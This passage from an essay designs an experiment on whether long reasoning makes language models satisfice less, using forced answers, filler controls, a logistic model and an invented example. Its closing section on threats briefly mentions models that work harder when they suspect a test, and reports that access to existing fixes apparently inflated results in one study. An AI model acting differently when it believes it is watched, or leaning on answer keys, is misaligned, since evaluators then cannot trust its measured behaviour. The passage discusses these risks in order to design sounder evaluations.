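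To find the commitment point, the experimenter cuts each trace at regular intervals and forces an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found that on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answers of Qwen3 models briefly changed and changed back about three times per trace. They therefore accepted a new answer only after it had lasted several steps in a row. With a three-step rule, the sequence B, B, C, B, D, D, D contains one change, from B to D.

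*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) describes a useful addition. It also cuts traces at every tenth of their length, but lets the model continue reasoning from each cut and counts how many continuations reach the original answer. A forced answer shows what the model would reply at that moment, while continuations show where its reasoning usually leads. If the forced answer at the 20 percent cut is wrong but nearly every continuation ends with the right one, the model still needed more reasoning at that point.

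The last measure compares the answer a model is made to give before any reasoning with its final answer. *REIN* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for a system that drafts an answer and then reflects on it. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0 percent) and made 22 of 2,454 right drafts wrong (0.9 percent).

Changing an answer doesn't always improve it. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a cue to reconsider turned 50,574 wrong answers to mathematics problems into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. On crosswords, the figures were 5,380 and 5,004, so the changes nearly canceled out. Neither set of counts shows how many of the remaining mistakes the models could have corrected, but counting only solvable puzzles would give a better idea.

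### What three hypotheses predict

One hypothesis is that longer reasoning reduces satisficing because the model does work that it skips in a fast reply. Another is that the model settles on the answer it would have given anyway and writes a trace that only looks like work.

A third possibility is that reasoning replaces simple shortcuts with elaborate ones. In the giraffe estimate, for example, the model did a lot of arithmetic before arriving at a convenient number. Position bias may also survive in a new form. When Buchanan and Foster had Qwen 3 8B reason before choosing, its measured position bias went from 0.305 to −1.141, where 0 means no bias. The model now favored the opposite position, and more strongly.

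The experimenter can detect elaborate shortcuts by planting one in an extra set of puzzles. Each puzzle could include a worked solution to an earlier version that differs by one clue. A model that reused this solution would reach a particular wrong answer, but it would have to read and adapt several steps to get there.

The table shows how high effort should compare with a fast reply under each hypothesis, except in the first row, which compares it with filler:

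| Measure | Reasoning reduces satisficing | Reasoning only adds the form of effort | Reasoning brings elaborate shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that change with the order | Fewer than with filler | About as many as with filler | Fewer than with filler |
| Accuracy on solvable puzzles | Rises, especially on hard ones | Hardly changes | Rises less, or falls where a shortcut is available |
| Unjustified "don't know" | Falls | Hardly changes | Falls, but wrong answers replace some of it |
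| Justified "don't know" | Holds steady or rises | Hardly changes | Falls |
| Commitment point | Later on hard puzzles | Early on easy and hard puzzles | Often late |
| Changes from the first forced answer | Mostly from wrong to right | Few | In both directions |
| Use of the planted solution | Falls | Hardly changes | Rises |

We would expect a smaller format effect whether the model does real work or takes an elaborate shortcut, so telling the two apart requires looking at accuracy, justified abstention and the planted solution. The same model's results could also match different columns for different kinds of puzzle.

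### The statistical model

A reply to a solvable puzzle falls short if it is wrong or says "don't know". A logistic model estimates the probability of this, p, from the conditions:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁R + b₂D + b₃S + b₄K + b₅(R × D) + b₆(R × S) + b₇(R × K) + b₈A

R is 1 for high-effort reasoning and 0 for filler of equal length. D is 1 for a hard puzzle, S is 1 if the prompt states the stakes, and K is 1 if the prompt offers "don't know" as an answer. A is the model's benchmark accuracy on the puzzle. The equation includes A because hard puzzles are more likely to have barely qualified as solvable.

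The most important interaction is R × D, with coefficient b₅. Satisficing theory predicts more shortcuts on hard questions, so if the content of the trace leads the model to work through a question instead of taking a shortcut, it should help most on hard questions and b₅ should be negative. If the trace helps equally on easy and hard puzzles, the cause might be more mundane, such as fewer slips in writing down the chosen letter.

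The experimenter should report the gap between hard and easy puzzles in percentage points alongside b₅, because b₅ can be small even when reasoning greatly narrows that gap. Suppose that the model falls short on 5 percent of easy puzzles and 20 percent of hard ones with filler, but on 1 and 4 percent with reasoning. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 3. But the odds of falling short are still 4.13 times as high on hard puzzles as on easy ones, compared with 4.75 times before, so b₅ is only ln(4.13/4.75), or −0.14. This happens because effects in a logistic model multiply the odds even without an interaction term, much as Krosnick's formula multiplies the conditions for satisficing.

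Survey research offers a precedent for this kind of interaction. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. In each, interviewers read two answers in one order to about half the respondents and in the reverse order to the rest. People tended to favor the answer they heard last, especially when the question was hard to understand.

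Holbrook and colleagues scored a question's difficulty by its number of sentences and the length of its sentences and words. Moving from the bottom of this scale to the top raised the predicted order effect by about 28 percentage points among people who hadn't finished high school, 21 points among those who had, and 1 point among those with some college education. They call this the first support for the prediction that ability and difficulty interact in their influence on order effects. However, the hard and easy questions were often about different topics, a problem the paired puzzles would avoid.

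The analysis should also treat each pair of puzzles as one independent observation, since we learn little about other puzzles from 160 replies to the same one. Kraishan collected 12,350 replies but used only five scenarios for each bias. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced the influence of an irrelevant number in all five scenarios that tested for it, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

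### An invented result

Suppose a model answers 1,000 solvable puzzles once in each order. These numbers are invented:

| Condition | Answers that change when the order is reversed |
|---|---|
| Fast reply | 120 |
| High-effort reasoning | 50 |
| Filler of equal length | 115 |

Reasoning removes 70 of the 120 changes. Filler, which adds as many tokens but no text about the puzzle, removes only 5. The other 65 of those 70 therefore seem to depend on the content of the trace.

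A difference of 65 is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is at most about 13. The 5 changes that filler removed could easily be due to chance, because their standard error could be as high as 15.

If the filler result had been 55, filler alone would have removed 65 of the changes, and the content of the trace would have removed 5 more. Most of the words in the trace would then have been unnecessary for this improvement. The model might still have used the filler for hidden computation, which would be the likelier explanation if accuracy also rose with filler.

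The subtraction assumes that filler only adds computation. But Baherwani and colleagues found that some filler also makes a model abandon the requested answer format. Brauer and colleagues found that the benefit of filler grew with its length up to a point, then declined at very long lengths.

Filler as long as a high-effort trace might therefore cause some changes itself. Suppose the extra computation removed 25 changes but the strange text caused 20 new ones. The total would still be 115 (120 − 25 + 20), but only 45 of the 70 removed changes would be due to the trace's content. Trying several kinds and lengths of filler would show how much the estimate depends on the filler used.

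Answers could become more consistent and still be wrong. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found that, as their traces went on, models became more confident in whichever answer they were already moving toward, which resolved some biases and created others. In the invented example, a rise in accuracy from 90 to 96 percent across both orders would show that the answers had improved.

### Threats to the experiment

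Some answers would change by chance even if the order stayed the same. The experimenter can measure this noise by asking each puzzle twice in the same order. Suppose 40 fast replies, 20 high-effort replies and 40 replies after filler change. Subtracting these from the earlier totals leaves roughly 80, 30 and 75 changes due to order. Reasoning would then remove 50 of the 80 changes in fast replies, 45 of them through the content of the trace.

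A model that has memorized a puzzle can answer it correctly without solving it, which would hide satisficing. Experimenters can prevent this by writing the puzzles after the model's training has ended, provided the puzzles don't closely copy a famous one. They should also block the model's access to the internet and to answer keys. Access to a key could make reasoning seem more useful than it is, as access to existing fixes apparently did for the models Sun and colleagues tested.

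A program can check the chosen answers to the puzzles, but essays or reports would need judges, and a long, earnest trace could impress them. The judges should see only the final text, in random order, with nothing to indicate the effort setting. Asking them to ignore such information may not be enough. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled with the names of more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly corrected this in Claude Code but not in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

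The experimenter can keep judges from rewarding length by setting a narrow word range for every answer and comparing only answers within it. People should also grade a sample of the answers, in case the model judges share a bias toward a particular style.

A model that suspects a test may work harder than usual. Dropping every reply whose trace mentions a test would bias the comparison, because fast replies have no traces to check. It would be better to write the puzzles as ordinary requests, such as planning a work schedule, and to keep the stated stakes believable. The experimenter could then tell the model in a random half of the conversations that it is being tested. If this makes no difference, either suspicion has little effect or the model suspected a test all along. Counting how often traces mention a test in the other half would help distinguish these two explanations.
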